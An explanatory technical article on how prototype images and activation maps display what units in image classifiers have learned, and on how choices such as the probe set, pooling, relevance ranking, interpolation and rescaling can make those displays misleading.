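# Prototype images and activation maps: how learned visual concepts are shown to people, and how the displays mislead

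## What prototype images and activation maps are

Researchers use prototype images and activation maps to show what a part of an image-recognition network has learned. Prototype images are the images, or cropped regions of images, in a given collection that produce the strongest responses from that part of the network. An activation map is a heatmap laid over an image, bright where the response is strong. The two usually appear together, often with a short name such as "striped fur."

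A "unit" is the part of the network on display, which may be a single artificial neuron or something more elaborate. A unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to an image, or to one place in an image. Its concept is the visual property people think it responds to, though they can be wrong.

### From an image to layers of numbers

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and produces a score for each class on its list. It does this through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical example of an older kind of classifier, the convolutional network. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, which are small templates of 7 by 7 weights, and each filter slides across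 the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the template. The network then sets negative sums to zero. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, one for each filter.

Each of the next layers processes the grids from the layer before it in much the same way. After five such layers, 256 grids of 6 by 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. The last layers combine these numbers without regard to position and turn the result into a probability for each class. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many passes through labelled photographs, until the right class tends to get the highest probability.

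A layer's output is a grid because the layer applies the same filter at every position and keeps the results in order. The number in the top left corner of a 6 by 6 grid comes from the top left of the picture. The grid is coarse because pooling and wide steps discard exact position at each stage. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the sizes for two networks of this family: the grid shrinks from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27, then 13 by 13, then 6 by 6, while the number of filters grows from 96 to 256. Losing exact position helps a network recognize a dog that has moved a few pixels to the left. When Zeiler and Fergus shifted their test images slightly, the first layer's numbers changed drastically and the top layer's changed far less.

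The top grid of a network shows only roughly where in the image a unit was active. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a network in which neighbouring cells of the top grid lie 32 pixels apart, and each cell can draw on a region of 195 by 195 pixels in an input of 227 by 227. For a cell in the middle, that is most of the picture. Vision transformers, a newer design, also have a grid, because they cut the image into patches and carry a list of numbers for each patch through the layers.

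### Neurons, directions, subspaces and sparse features

The obvious candidate for a unit is a neuron, which in a convolutional network usually means one channel: a filter together with its grid of activations. (Usage varies. Girshick and colleagues treat every cell of the top grid as a unit of its own, and then note that only 256 of the 9,216 are functionally unique.)

Many neurons seem to respond to a single concept, but some, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the network of Girshick and colleagues fires on both dog faces and arrays of dots. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although cats and cars share no evident feature that would explain this. No single name can be right for such neurons, and according to *PURE* (2024), a paper on separating their features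 in vision models, they add ambiguity to any interpretation.

A common explanation is that networks spread each property over many neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons why researchers turned to directions instead. At any one place in the grid, a layer with $n$ channels produces a list of $n$ numbers, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which one can treat as a point in an $n$-dimensional space. A direction is a list of weights $v$ of the same length, and its activation is the weighted sum

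$$v \cdot a = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots + v_n a_n .$$

A neuron is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer with 256 channels can have at most 256 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more properties than that, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap, and a single neuron then contributes to several of them. The network's non-linear steps, such as setting negative sums to zero, help limit the resulting interference.

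For some years, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random directions in the same layer. Both sets looked equally coherent to them, and they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct labelled concepts the neurons in a 256-neuron layer matched, then rotated the space at random and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80 per cent fewer concepts, although it carries the same information and supports the same classifications. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), single neurons also matched most concepts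 better than the best rotated directions did.

The second result is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's impression of a row of pictures, although it does depend on the list of concepts. But it covers only random directions, not those that someone has searched for, and there are several ways to search.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept, such as "striped". They collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the network, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped". In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

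One direction may still be too narrow for a concept that varies in several ways. A subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions, can capture more of that variation. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues cut images into segments and cluster the segments by their activations. They then use the main directions of variation within each cluster as the basis of a subspace. A segment activates the concept to the degree that its activations project onto that subspace.

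Sparse autoencoder features are directions as well, but a second network finds them, without a list of concepts to start from. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. The autoencoder turns the activations $a$ of one patch into a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

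ReLU again sets negative numbers to zero, and the autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. Training penalises the error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$ and, with an adjustable weight, the amount of activity in $f$. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each patch with a few active entries out of many (24,576 in one model by Stevens and colleagues). Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, but this needs checking case by case. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in the vision model DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the images that activated it most in ImageNet, a large public collection, were of lamps.

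### The standard display

The display looks much the same for any kind of unit. It has a row of the images that activate the unit most strongly, with five in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), nine in Zeiler and Fergus, and sixteen in Girshick and colleagues. A map, laid over each image or applied as a mask, shows where the unit was active. The display often includes a name for the unit as well.

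The row is there to show what the unit responds to, and the maps to show where in each image it does so. Viewers need the second because photographs contain many things at once. Zeiler and Fergus print one row of patches that seem to have little in common. Only a further picture of each patch, in which they traced the response back to the pixels that had caused it, made clear that the unit responds to the grass in the background. (A picture of that kind is an attribution map: a separate method estimates which pixels were the cause, whereas an activation map simply displays the unit's own grid.)

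Either people or a program can name a unit. Zhou and colleagues asked paid workers to name the common theme of a unit's top images. Bau and colleagues automated this using images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. Their program compares the regions where a unit is most active with the regions that carry each label, and divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04.

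That threshold is low. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* presents a unit as an airplane detector on the basis of a 9.0 per cent overlap. A unit can also meet the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match, so a polysemantic unit may get a clean one-word name. Two reasonable names for the same unit can also differ a good deal. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

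### Activation and relevance

A viewer cannot tell from the images and maps whether the unit matters to the classifier's decision. Activation measures how strongly a unit responds. Relevance is how much the unit, or a region of the image, contributed to the output, so a unit can have high activation but low relevance.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car. For each position of the square, they recorded the activity of the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer and the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The channel responded to the text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to human faces, while the class score depended on a dog. Someone who had seen only the activation map would have correctly located what the channel responded to but drawn the wrong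 conclusion about what the classification depended on.

The arithmetic is easiest in a network whose class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's units. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activation of unit $i$ over the grid and $w_{k,i}$ its weight for class $k$, the score for the class is

$$s_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, \bar{a}_i ,$$

and unit $i$ contributes $w_{k,i}\,\bar{a}_i$. With a weight near zero even a very active unit adds next to nothing, and with a negative weight it counts against the class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses such weights to rank the units for each class. Grobrügge and colleagues split the score in a similar way among their subspaces, plus a remainder for whatever the subspaces miss, so that the parts add up exactly to the whole.

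For units deeper inside the network there is no single weight to read off, and researchers have to estimate. Kim and colleagues ask how the score $h_k$ for class $k$ would change if the activations moved a very small step in the direction $v$ of a concept:

$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v .$$

They then report the share of images in the class for which $S$ is positive. For zebras and "striped", a share near 1 means that a little more stripedness would raise the zebra score for almost every zebra image. This is a measure of sensitivity, which differs from contribution because an inactive unit contributes nothing to the sum above, yet the score might well rise sharply if the unit became active.

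Stevens and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues' method finds correlations and cannot establish that a concept drives the decision. They prefer to suppress a feature inside the network and compare the outputs before and after. The objection is somewhat unfair, since the derivative used in the method does describe how the output responds to a change in the activations. It is a stronger objection to the concept label, because a direction learned from photographs of striped things and labelled "stripes" may represent more than stripes.

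Activation and relevance are still related. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that a few units play important roles in classification performance, and that the units that matter to the most classes also tend to match a nameable concept more closely. This is a tendency across a layer, so the particular unit in a display may not follow it.

### Three meanings of "prototype"

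The word causes confusion, because three groups of researchers use it for different things.

In these displays, a prototype is usually one of the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Grobrügge and colleagues, for instance, use the word for the image segments with the highest activation scores in a sample. These examples come from the extreme end of the unit's range, so they are not typical, even though the word ordinarily suggests something typical.

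Part-prototype networks classify a new image by comparing its regions with stored regions of training images, which are called prototypes. The best-known early example is ProtoPNet, which adds up the evidence from these comparisons for each class. Unlike a row of top images, which is only a display, these prototypes are part of the computation, so removing one would change the classifier. The drawback, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, is that the network has to be designed this way from the start, so the method cannot be applied to an arbitrary existing model.

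In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) define a prototype as a representative prediction. They compute the relevance of every unit for every training image of a class, cluster the images by these relevances, and take the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For flamingos, different clusters correspond to different perspectives or distances. Since a centre is rarely an actual image, they show the training image closest to it. This kind of prototype is typical, and it describes a whole decision, to which the concepts "feather", "red color" and "water" may each contribute. Yeh and colleagues note a related, older use of "prototype" for representative samples of a training set.

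From here on "prototype image" has the first meaning only.

### A short history

Researchers were already interpreting units by looking at the inputs that excite them most when Szegedy and colleagues questioned the practice in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus, and Girshick and colleagues, published their rows of top patches the same year. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues added names written by paid workers. Network Dissection automated the naming in 2017, and concept activation vectors, which first appeared late that year and were formally published in 2018, let users supply their own concepts. From 2019, researchers focused on finding concepts without anyone specifying them. ACE cut the images of a class into segments and clustered them, ICE factorised the network's activation grids, and CRAFT used square crops. MCD allowed a concept to fill a subspace, and Grobrügge and colleagues built on that method.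 Sparse autoencoders became prominent through work on language models in 2023 and 2024. Stevens and colleagues applied them to vision transformers in 2025, still displaying each feature as a set of top images with the active patches highlighted.

### An invented example

Suppose someone wants to explain one unit in a network that classifies birds. The person runs 50,000 images through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and displays the nine images with the highest activations.

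All nine show gulls over water. They are the only images of gulls in the collection, so it has none of a gull on a roof or in a ploughed field.

The nine pictures are prototype images in the first sense. They don't show whether the classifier relies on this unit when it labels a bird a gull. The caption under the row is still blank, and readers may like to write down a name for the concept before going on. We have not yet established what the unit responds to.

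## Choosing the prototype images

The row of nine gulls is the result of several decisions. The maker of such a display first picks a probe set, the collection of images to search, and computes the unit's activation at every grid position of every image. The maker then reduces each grid to a single score, ranks the images from highest to lowest, keeps the first few, drops near-duplicates, and often crops or masks the images that remain. A different choice at almost any step can give the same unit a different row.

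### The probe set

The search can return only images in the probe set. In the example, nine of the 50,000 images fill the row. Without those nine, the same unit would have nine other prototype images, and a viewer would have no reason to think of gulls.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much can depend on this choice. They took one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it with two collections in turn: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103). Both come with labels for objects and their parts. With Network Dissection, the naming program of Bau and colleagues, the two collections led to very different names for 60 of 123 neurons. Neuron 239, for instance, was a "pool table" unit according to ADE20k and a "horse" unit according to Pascal. (Pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant"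 differ only in vocabulary, and Ramaswamy and colleagues treat them as similar.)

Such neurons might be polysemantic, responding to pool tables as well as horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this because a neuron's score for the name it got from the other collection was usually below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the score is the overlap as a share of the total area. A neuron that responds to every horse but also to other things will still score low for "horse" in a collection where horses are rare.

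Concept activation vectors also changed. Across 32 fairly common concepts, the two collections' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections differ in make-up. For example, dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. The experiment compared names and directions, not rows of pictures, but a row should depend on the probe set at least as much, since all its pictures come from that set.

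They advise using a probe set that resembles the images the network was trained on. This makes sense for explaining how a network behaves on its usual input. It helps less when someone suspects that two things, such as gulls and water, nearly always appear together in those images and needs unusual pictures to tell them apart.

The training images are the closest match and usually the largest pool, but training adjusted the network's weights to fit exactly these pictures. If the unit is a direction or subspace that was later fitted to the same pictures, a tidy row of prototypes may partly reflect that second fit. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore rank images from the test set. Grobrügge and colleagues search for concepts in 400 training images per class but display prototypes from the validation images, to check that the concept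 carries over to pictures that weren't used to define it. This leaves a smaller pool, as ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class.

The maker can also restrict the search to one class, a choice that Vielhaben and colleagues leave to the user. A one-class search suits a narrow question, such as which pictures of gulls activate the unit most. But every image in the row will then show a gull, whatever the unit responds to. A search across all classes avoids this problem, but the images may differ in so many ways that viewers struggle to find what they share.

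### From a grid to one score

A neuron, a direction or a sparse autoencoder feature has a single number as its activation at each position, but a subspace takes more work. Vielhaben and colleagues write the list of activations at one position, $\phi$, as a sum of parts, one for each concept they have found and one for the remainder:

$$\phi = \phi^1 + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{n_c} + \phi^{\perp} .$$

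The activation of concept $l$ is the length of its part, $\lVert \phi^l \rVert_2$. Length doesn't depend on direction, so two patches whose parts point in opposite directions within the subspace can have the same activation and appear side by side in the row.

The next step is to pool the positions into one score per image. For a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns with activations $a_{xy}$, the two common rules are the maximum and the mean:

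$$s_{\max} = \max_{x,y} a_{xy}, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{x,y} a_{xy} .$$

Suppose the bird classifier has a 7 by 7 grid of 49 cells. In one of the gull images, the unit has an activation of 10 in one cell and 0 in the other 48. A different pale bird fills another image, and there the unit has an activation of 2 in every cell.

| Image | Activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
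| Gull | one cell at 10, 48 at 0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Other pale bird | 49 cells at 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gull scores five times as high as the other bird under maximum pooling, but mean pooling puts the other bird ahead by a factor of almost ten. The gull's one active cell would have to reach 98 for the two means to be equal. The row of nine gulls therefore results from using maximum pooling. Someone who had used the mean could have shown a row of other pale birds and been just as correct about which images scored highest.

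The same thing happens in real networks. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares the maximum with the sum in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The sum gives the same order as the mean when all the grids are the same size. For channel 323 in one of the later layers, the maximum selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs, while the sum selected scenes of the sea. For channel 126 in a nearby layer, the maximum selected bow ties and neckties, and the sum selected round shapes and the colour orange.

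The sum favours images in which a pattern covers a large area or occurs many times, as the texture of water does. With the maximum, an image of a small object such as a bow tie can also rank high, but so can an image where one odd patch happened to produce a high value. Achtibat and colleagues consider the dogs' legs and the orange shapes to be the misleading rows, so by their judgement each rule failed once. Neither is a safe default, because nobody knows the size of the concept in advance. Earlier work that they cite found the sum better for simple concepts and the maximum better for complex ones, and proposed taking the maximum within small neighbourhoods and adding up the results. Sorting the images once by each rule is a simpler precaution, and it takes almost no extra computation once the grids exist. If the two rows seem to show different concepts, the unit should be given a more cautious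 name.

Negative activations cancel positive ones in the sum, so an image with strong evidence both for and against the concept can score near zero. Setting the negative values to zero before adding prevents this.

### How many images to keep

The number of images in the row is usually called $k$. Achtibat and colleagues mostly show eight, and Grobrügge and colleagues show ten. Viewers can take in a small row at a glance, and it contains only images from the very top of the range. A larger row is more likely to show a polysemantic unit's second meaning, although Achtibat and colleagues warn that even many examples may show only one meaning.

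In the invented example, only nine images in the collection contain a gull, so a row of twelve would have had to include three without one. Those three might have changed the viewer's mind about the name. Nine is an ordinary number of images to show, but here it also makes the row look most uniform.

Near-duplicates waste places in a small row. Two frames of the same scene, taken a second apart, produce almost the same activations, so they rank next to each other and the second adds little information. A simple remedy is to go down the ranked list and skip any image that closely matches one already in the row. The caption should then say that near-duplicates were skipped, since the row is no longer strictly the top nine.

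Removing duplicates does not help if the whole probe set is too uniform. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of Caltech-UCSD Birds 200, which consists mostly of bird pictures. They suggest adding images from elsewhere, because a viewer cannot single out the property that matters when the best examples all look nearly identical. They also describe clustering a larger set of strongly activating images and showing examples from each cluster. This makes the row more varied, but it doesn't establish which variants matter to the network.

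### Crops and masks

The unit may have responded to only a small part of the photograph. Achtibat and colleagues therefore crop each image to the receptive field of the most active cell, which is the part of the picture that can influence that cell. Nothing outside the crop can have affected the cell, so the crop sets an upper limit on the size of the concept. In the upper layers this limit is loose, because the receptive field may cover most of the picture.

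They then make an attribution map of the crop and smooth it. To narrow the crop down further, they black out every part where the map is below 40 per cent of its highest value.

One row of images from Achtibat and colleagues includes a bird with a striking red dot on its head and a power drill giving off a blue spark. After cropping and masking, the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks beside the drill remained. Another row includes a field of flowers, which was selected because of some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that the full images had distracted them too.

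Masking can also mislead, because the 40 per cent cutoff is a choice and the pixels just below it did contribute something. A viewer who sees only the masked image can't judge whether the missing surroundings mattered. Showing the full image next to the masked one avoids this but takes more space.

### Segments instead of grid cells

A crop around a grid cell is rectangular, but few objects are, so several methods first divide each image into regions and treat those regions as candidates for the row. These methods belong to a line of work on finding concepts automatically, in which each method tries to fix a fault in an earlier one.

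ACE, from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), takes a trained classifier and a set of images of one class. It cuts the images into segments at three levels of resolution, intended to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It then groups segments with similar activations, treats each group as a concept, and scores each concept's importance with the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues. The segmentation is fast but crude, and some segments are meaningless or contain several things.

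Preparing the segments for the network also causes problems. A network like this expects a full rectangular image, so ACE pads each segment with a uniform colour and enlarges it to fit. Grobrügge and colleagues object that this distorts the segment's proportions, discards its scale and adds noise. For example, a distant gull and a close one would reach the network at the same size, each surrounded by flat colour that wouldn't appear in a photograph.

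Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid the problem by not cutting up the image at all. Their method, ICE, works on the activation grids. If $A$ is a table with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel, ICE looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

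$$A \approx S P .$$

Each row of $P$ is a direction that serves as a concept, and the matching column of $S$ holds that concept's activation at every position. Because $P$ and $S$ have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of splitting the table and found that this one did best, both in calculations and in tests with people.

CRAFT combines the two ideas. Grobrügge and colleagues say it takes square crops from the images, enlarges the crops without padding them, and applies the same kind of factorisation to their activations. It measures importance with Sobol indices, which express how much of the variation in an output is due to each input.

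MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, again uses the full image and its grid but allows each concept several dimensions. It first tries to write the activations at each position as a combination of those at a few other positions. Positions whose activations can be written in terms of one another form a cluster, and each cluster yields one subspace. As prototypes, Vielhaben and colleagues choose the $k$ test images with the highest maximum activation over the grid.

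In 2025, Grobrügge and colleagues published HU-MCD, which keeps the subspaces but replaces the grid cells with segments. They made this change because they found the highlighted grid regions ambiguous. The coarse grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so a highlighted block may contain half a wing and some sky.

They segment each image with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines the objects in an image. They use its finest division, ignore segments that cover less than 1 per cent of the image, and compute activations for each remaining segment separately. Because they rank segments rather than whole images, a small bird and a large one each count as one segment, and they don't have to choose between the maximum and the mean activation over a whole image.

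To avoid ACE's padding, they pass the image through the network together with a mask, and after each layer they discard the values that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer still receives the unmasked image, because otherwise a neatly outlined car tyre might turn into a uniform patch. They also shrink the mask slightly for any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, because a large background segment can reveal the outline of whatever is in front of it, such as a gull-shaped hole in the water around a gull.

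Participants found these prototypes easier to recognise than those of ACE and MCD. But the outlines come from a second network, trained on hand-drawn masks, so they would look sensible even if the classifier did not use them. A unit that responds to the boundary between a bird and the water would be illustrated with a row of birds or a row of water, because no segment consists of the boundary. Blocky regions are harder to read, but their shape comes from the classifier.

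### Ranking by relevance

All the methods described so far sort images by activation. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this can select images on which the unit is very active but not useful to the network, and they propose sorting by relevance instead.

They estimate relevance by starting from the score of one class and distributing it backwards through the layers. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and is connected to unit $j$ in the next layer with weight $w_{ij}$, it adds $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the input of $j$. It receives the same share of the relevance of $j$:

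$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j , \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} .$$

In this basic form, each layer's relevances add up to the same total. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter at a chosen layer, where only the relevance of a chosen unit continues downwards. The resulting map shows the pixels that mattered to the class through that unit. To choose prototype images, Achtibat and colleagues replace the activation with $R$ and again take either the maximum or the sum over the grid.

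Ranking images by activation can give a different order from ranking them by relevance. Suppose two units feed a third with weights 1 and −1, and the third sets negative sums to zero. An image that gives both units an activation of 10 produces $10 - 10 = 0$, so nothing passes on to later layers, and both units have zero relevance along this path. An image with activations of 3 and 1 produces 2, and the first unit gets a relevance of $\tfrac{3}{2}R$, where $R$ is the relevance of the third. Ranking by activation puts the first image higher for both units, even though neither contributes to the network's output along this path for that image.

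In VGG-16, ranking images by activation and ranking them by relevance gave considerably different results. One channel was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. When the images were ranked by relevance, the top classes were alligator, limousine and crocodile, and the images were mostly grey. In the top image by relevance, an alligator, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total. In the top image by activation, an ambulance, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent.

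A channel in a variant of the same network looked like a detector of thin white lines, because its most activating images showed spiders' webs and whiskers. The relevance ranking returned mostly written characters. From these, Achtibat and colleagues discovered that the network used watermarks on the photographs to recognise several classes, including safes and can openers. The activation row was not wrong, since the letters are also made of thin white lines, but nobody would have thought of watermarks from looking at it.

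The two rankings selected sets of images that overlapped by less than 0.3 on average across the channels of a layer, even when both rankings used the sum. This figure is hard to interpret for early layers, because a unit there may respond to red stripes, which occur in a huge number of images. Two rows of images can therefore show the same concept without sharing any images.

Relevance also helps when a row of images is too varied, because the maker can compute it for one class at a time and print a separate row for each. For one channel, the classes that relied on it most were strawberry, ambulance and hen, and the images selected for them shared red berries, red stripes and red combs, respectively. Selecting images by label and then sorting them by activation is not equivalent, because a unit can be highly active in a picture of a hen and still count against the class "hen".

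Achtibat and colleagues also found that relevance rankings changed less between the maximum and the sum. They count this stability in favour of relevance, but it does not make the images more representative of what activates the unit. They call the dogs' legs for channel 323 misleading because the network mostly uses the channel for sea creatures and divers. But the legs still produce its highest single activations, and someone who wants to know what could activate the unit by accident should see them.

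The two rankings therefore measure different things, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both. If there is room for only one row, the maker should choose the ranking that matches the caption: activation for "responds to" and relevance for "the classifier uses this for". Computing relevance also requires an output to start from, whereas activation can rank images for any network, including one trained without labels that has no class scores.

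### Recent practice

Two papers from 2026 show that the basic method for choosing prototype images has changed little, although the unit is now often a sparse autoencoder feature and another model is often the first to view the images.

In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) work with models that answer questions about images. Their autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each patch and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can vanish from a patch just because others were stronger. They discard features that are active in too few training images. For each remaining feature, they combine its activations across all patches of an image into one score, select the images with the highest scores, and cut out the patches where the feature is most active. An external model then writes a short label for what the patches have in common. They use the labels only to sort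 the features into 64 groups.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) depend more on their labels, because they use them to build a second classifier that bases its decisions on named concepts. Their autoencoder receives one list of numbers for the whole image, so they don't need to choose a pooling step after it. They too search the training images. For each feature, they give the language model GPT-4.1 the ten most activating images, with the important regions highlighted, and ten images that do not activate the feature. Five of those ten are random and five are the ones most similar to the activating images, so the model has to find a property that distinguishes the activating images from similar ones. A row of nine pictures of gulls over water has no such comparison images, so any property the pictures share could be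 the feature's name.

Even then, De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis. They have the model mark whether the named property is present in up to 1,000 images per concept, with a grid of the 25 most activating images as a reference. Up to half are images on which the feature is active, chosen from the upper end of its range but spread across classes so that none dominates. The others are images on which it is inactive, and again include look-alikes. The new classifier learns from these marks rather than from the feature's activations.

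## Drawing and reading the activation map

The heatmap on each image in the row starts from the grid of activations that the maker pooled into a single score to rank that image. Turning the grid into a heatmap takes several steps, and some of the choices change what viewers conclude.

### From 49 numbers to an overlay

Suppose the bird classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its 7 by 7 grid then has one number for every square of 32 by 32 pixels, so 49 numbers cover 50,176 pixels.

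The simplest map would give each square a single colour. Most displays interpolate instead, which produces smooth edges. In bilinear interpolation, the program places each number at the centre of its square and gives every other pixel a weighted average of the four nearest centres. For a pixel that lies a fraction $u$ of the way across from one centre to the next and a fraction $v$ of the way down, the value is

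$$S = (1-u)(1-v)\,a_{00} + u(1-v)\,a_{10} + (1-u)v\,a_{01} + uv\,a_{11} ,$$

where the four $a$'s are the activations at the surrounding centres.

Interpolation turns the one active cell of the gull image into a soft spot 64 pixels wide, with a value of 10 in the middle, 5 at 16 pixels to either side, and 0 at 32 pixels. The network computed only one number there, and the gradual fading comes from the interpolation formula. A viewer may wrongly take the fading to mean that the unit detected a rounded patch of the bird, with less certainty at the edges. Any match between the edge of the spot and the edge of a wing is a coincidence. Drawing each cell as a plain square looks cruder but shows the true resolution. Anyone who prefers the smooth version can state the grid size in the caption.

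The program then divides the values by some constant to bring them between 0 and 1, looks up a colour for each value, and mixes the colours with the photograph:

$$\text{shown pixel} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{photograph} + \alpha\cdot\text{map colour} .$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the map easy to see but tints the part of the photograph that the viewer needs to inspect. A white wing under a red spot no longer looks white, which is a problem if the unit responds to white. An alternative is to darken the inactive parts, which keeps the true colours in the active region but hides the surroundings.

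Class activation maps look much like activation maps, but they add up the grids of many channels, each weighted by its importance for one class. They therefore describe a class score and cannot stand in for the map of a single unit. According to *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), the original method and two of its best-known successors, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, all use bilinear interpolation. Because activation maps are enlarged the same way, much of the criticism of class activation maps applies to them too.

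### Where to set the threshold

Some displays replace the gradual colours with an outline or a mask, which requires a threshold. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues set one threshold per unit. Their program collects the unit's activations at every grid position of every image in the probe set, and chooses the value $T$ that only 0.5 per cent of them exceed:

$$P(a > T) = 0.005 .$$

The program enlarges each grid by bilinear interpolation and marks the pixels where the result is at least $T$.

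The 50,000 images in the invented example have 2,450,000 grid positions, so $T$ is the value that the 12,250 highest activations exceed. The nine gull images have 441 positions in total. Unless the unit is almost always at zero, at least 11,809 of the positions above the threshold are in images that the row doesn't show.

If $T$ is 3, the mask on the gull image covers about 1,400 pixels, or 3 per cent of the picture. The image of the other pale bird has an activation of 2 in every cell, so it has no mask. If $T$ were 1.5, the mask would cover that whole image. The threshold depends on the probe set as well as the unit, and adding thousands of pictures that excite the unit would raise the threshold and shrink every mask.

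Other displays set a separate threshold for each image. To mark the region of a new photograph that matches a prototype, the part-prototype network ProtoPNet enlarges a grid of similarity scores, as is done with an activation map, and applies a cutoff. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) gives the cutoff as the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, while *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the 90th. A percentile cutoff marks roughly the same share of every image, even when nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype. Achtibat and colleagues set the cutoff for their attribution maps at 40 per cent of each map's highest value, which also leaves something visible in every image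 with a positive peak.

### Rescaling hides the strength of the response

The constant used to scale the values to between 0 and 1 matters even more. Programs often divide each map by its own highest value, as *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes for Grad-CAM. This guarantees a bright spot in every picture, but the picture no longer shows how strongly the unit responded.

| Image | Highest activation | Brightest value, own scale | Brightest value, shared scale |
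|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Other pale bird | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

When each map is coloured on its own scale, the two images look equally strong at their brightest points, and so would an image with a peak of only 0.01. The pale-bird image may even look stronger overall, because all 49 of its cells have the highest value and therefore get the brightest colour.

The remedy is to divide all maps of a unit by the same number and print the highest activation under each picture. With a divisor of 10, the gull's map keeps its bright spot and the other bird's map has a faint, even tint. The divisor could be the unit's highest activation in the probe set. If one image has a far higher activation than the rest, a high percentile works better, and the program can show all values above it in the brightest colour.

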